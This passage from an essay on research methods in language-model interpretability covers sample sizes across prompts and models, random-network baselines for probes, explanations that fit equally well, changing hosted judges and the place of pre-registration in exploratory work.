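observations. At a rate of 35%, the standard error is then about 4.9 percentage points, not the 1.5 points that a calculation based on 1,000 independent answers would give. The true margin of error is more than three times as wide.

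Sampling more answers per prompt barely helps. Even with unlimited answers, 50 prompts would be equivalent to at most 50/0.5, or 100, independent observations. Spreading the same 1,000 answers over 200 prompts, five per prompt, gives the equivalent of about 333.

This calculation assumes the claim is about prompts. In psychology the population is usually people, but a claim about language models can concern several populations, and each needs a different kind of repetition.

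| Claim | What has to vary | One observation |
|---|---|---|
| This vector reduces sycophancy in this model | Test questions | A question |
| This recipe produces a working vector for this model | Contrast pairs used to build the vector | A newly built vector |
| This training process produces this circuit | Random starting weights | A training run |
| Chat models in general respond this way | Developers, data and designs | A model, or perhaps a model family |

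Researchers often test the first claim and then write as if they had tested the last. Suppose steering reduces sycophancy in all five models that a team tries. If the effect were equally likely to go either way in each model, the probability that all five would agree is

$$2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

The sign test uses only the direction of each model's result. When five models all agree, its two-sided p-value is 0.0625. Running more prompts per model can't bring this below 0.05, because more prompts make each direction more certain but don't add a sixth model. With six models in agreement, the p-value is 0.031.

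A test that also uses the sizes of the effects can give a smaller p-value. If the five models improve by 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 points, an ordinary t-test gives a p-value below 0.001. But that test assumes that effects are roughly normally distributed across a population of models, and that the five were drawn from it independently and at random, which they were not.

### Models that researchers choose

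Researchers usually study models that they can download and run on their own hardware. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that even the full set of existing models isn't a representative sample of possible ones, because developers build them for particular research or commercial purposes. The models may also have learned from much of the same text. If shared training data gave their effects a correlation of 0.5, five models would be equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones under the formula for prompts. If three of the five were Llama models and two were Qwen models, a cautious reader might count only two families, and a sign test on two families that agree gives a p-value of 0.5.

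Researchers can rarely test a large sample of models, so the usual significance tests don't carry over to claims about models in general. Researchers can instead deliberately choose models that differ in ways that might matter. A second model family is more informative than three more sizes of the first. Researchers can then report the result for each model rather than a single average.

A claim about a single model does not need to be tested on others. A psychologist seldom cares about one volunteer, but millions of people may use the same chat model, so its developer has good reason to want to know whether steering works on that particular model. In that case, the team should focus on testing new prompts and constructing the vector repeatedly.

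Trott also asks what it would mean for a finding to hold in a second model. A circuit found in one model might match a circuit in another in five ways:

- **Function:** components in both models do the same job.
- **Development:** they appear at the same stage of training.
- **Position:** they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- **Relations:** they connect to other components in the same way.
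- **Configuration:** they correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations.

Trott tested the scheme on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using the Pythia research models. Pythia includes four model sizes, each with nine versions that differ only in their random starting weights. In almost all of these models, the heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens of training data. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token. The heads' location was much less consistent. In the smallest models, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run.

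The agreement in timing is probably real, but the 95% figure is weaker evidence of it than it seems. Any two curves that start low and end high will look alike, and most of the checkpoints came from the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps, so differences later in training could easily be missed. All the models also learned from the same data, and Trott measured where the heads attend without testing what they contribute to the output. He presents the experiment as an easy case, arguing that if findings didn't generalise here, they would be unlikely to generalise for more complicated circuits.

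The five kinds of match are useful for replications whatever one makes of the Pythia results. There is no reason to expect even two models with the same design and data to use the same numbered head for the same function. A team that finds the function in a different layer has therefore confirmed a claim about function but contradicted one about position. The attempts to detect injected concepts in Llama 3.1 405B faced this problem, because the relative depth that worked for Claude may have been wrong for Llama. A registration for a second model should state which kind of match would count as success and give a rule for finding the layer.

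### Exact interventions and vague concepts

Medical researchers randomise because patients who get a drug might otherwise differ from those who don't. A steering experiment can ask the same model the same question with and without the vector, so it doesn't need to balance groups or account for dropouts. Many of the procedures in a clinical trial are therefore unnecessary. Blinding is still useful for the person or judge scoring the answers, who could otherwise favour the steered ones.

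In steering experiments, the concept being studied is much less precise than the intervention meant to change it. A doctor who counts deaths knows what the count measures, but a team can add a vector of length 5 at layer 15 and still be unsure whether it has changed sycophancy, agreement in general or a preference for the word "No". Pre-registration doesn't resolve this ambiguity, so the team still needs null directions and questions on which the user is right.

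Interpretability studies have a more basic version of the same problem, because they may find a concept in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotion, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

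The paper applies the same idea to neural networks by analysing networks with random weights. It cites studies in which several popular methods, including SAEs, circuit discovery and probes (small classifiers that try to read a concept from the activations), return plausible explanations for such networks. Some of these results are ordinary false positives. If a researcher tests 600 activation patterns for correlation with film-review sentiment, about 30 will pass a 0.05 threshold by chance, and a standard correction removes them.

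Other results survive that correction. In one experiment, the team trained probes on the activations of BERT, an older language model from Google, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. At every layer, the probes did far better than chance. The team then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the probes on the trained network did not do significantly better at any layer. A random network still produces different activations for "awful" and "wonderful", so a probe can learn to tell them apart. The probe's success therefore shows that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't show that BERT learned to compute it.

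Probes still identified each word's part of speech better from the middle layers of the trained BERT than from the random copies. In a test on a Pythia model, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word embeddings, which are the activations before the first layer, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Probes on the final layers did significantly better than probes on layers with random weights, so the model had apparently learned some geography beyond what the embeddings contained.

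The tests use the same counting formula as SteerCheck, with random networks in place of null directions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the method partly because it takes little compute, and notes that 20 random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, which is true for a single test. But a researcher who tests all 12 layers of BERT and multiplies each p-value by 12 cannot get a corrected p-value below 12/21, or 0.57, with 20 random networks, and would need at least 239 to reach 0.05.

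A random-network baseline suits probes, SAEs and circuits, but it makes little sense for most steering experiments, because a network with random weights writes gibberish and has no sycophancy to reduce. Steering experiments can use vectors recomputed from shuffled labels as the control instead. Neuroscientists have no control as good as the random-network baseline, because nobody can randomise a living brain's connections while keeping everything else the same.

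### Explanations that fit equally well

Random baselines can't help when two explanations of a trained network are equally good. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, in the way that a poll estimates the result of an election. An explanation $e$ is a simpler model that answers questions about the network, such as what it would output if someone set a certain activation to zero. Its error is the average gap between its answers and the network's:

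$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

The researcher chooses the range of questions $q$, the kinds of explanation to consider and the measure of the gap $D$. If only one explanation has the lowest error, researchers call the problem identifiable. If several tie, more data of the same kind won't separate them.

Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. One researcher claims that A alone is the circuit, and another claims that B alone is. Each removes the other component and finds that the output is still correct for both inputs. Both circuits pass the test, and both are as small as possible. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and one component is set to zero.

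| Intervention | Network's output | Predicted by "A alone" | Predicted by "B alone" | Predicted by "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the explanation with both components is right every time. If the team had run the original test on a million more inputs, the explanations would still have been tied, and if they had pre-registered it, the test would have confirmed whichever circuit they named. The larger samples and fixed plans that psychologists adopted don't address this problem. Solving it requires new kinds of intervention, which are much easier to carry out in a network than in a brain.

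The proposal still lets researchers pick questions that favour a preferred explanation, provided they state the choice. It also calls for uncertainty estimates and, if explanations tie, a list of all that survive. That seems reasonable for a two-component example. For a circuit in a large model, perhaps nobody knows how to list the alternatives, but a paper that admits this would still be more informative than one that presents its circuit as the only possible one.

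### Instruments that disappear

Psychologists can expect a new group of students to resemble the last, even though they can't test the same volunteers twice under identical conditions. Researchers who use a hosted model as the judge in a steering experiment may lose access to that model altogether when the provider updates or retires it. Besançon, Nosek and colleagues give a small example in *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research* (2024). They registered a plan to summarise a panel discussion with a language model and published the exact prompts, along with one sentence they later added. But the plan identifies the model only as ChatGPT-4o, a hosted product, so a reader who sends the same prompts may not get the same model.

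Raw records matter more here than in most psychology experiments because the model that judges the answers may change between runs. Medical laboratories keep frozen blood samples so that they can repeat an analysis with a newer test, and stored answers serve the same purpose. Suppose a rerun with a new judge gives 44% sycophantic answers instead of 35%. If the new judge also marks 88 of the original 200 answers as sycophantic, where the old one marked 70, the change of judge can account for the whole difference. Nobody could check this without the original text. A judge with downloadable weights is a better choice, even if it is slightly less accurate, because its version stays available and others can measure its errors.

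### Exploratory work

Registration is designed for testing hypotheses, but much interpretability research is done to find them. Besançon and colleagues, who faced the same difficulty in data visualisation research, conclude that registration is probably valuable for controlled experiments and performance benchmarks, but less clearly so for design work, in which each step depends on the last. One panellist, Miriah Meyer, argued that it could even do harm by imposing the standards of hypothesis testing on research with other aims. Another, Tamarinde Haven, who spoke about qualitative research, described a registration as "a plan, not a prison" and argued that it can record what researchers expected even when they are only exploring.

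By this standard, a dose comparison for a steering vector should be pre-registered, but a first look through 30,000 SAE features shouldn't have to be. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work from its framework. A running log suits exploration better because it records how many features a researcher looked at before choosing the ones reported in the paper.

Exploration becomes a problem when a paper presents exploratory findings as tested. Tran's probe pattern, for example, mostly failed on new questions. A neuroscientist with such a pattern may have to wait a year for more scans, and so be strongly tempted to publish the existing result. A model researcher has little excuse for skipping the confirmation, because new questions can be written in a day.

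That excuse is more reasonable when the claim is about models in general. Only a few developers release large model families with open weights, and a team that explores all of them has none left for an independent test. The team could set one family aside at the start. Otherwise it has to register its prediction and wait for the next release to test it.
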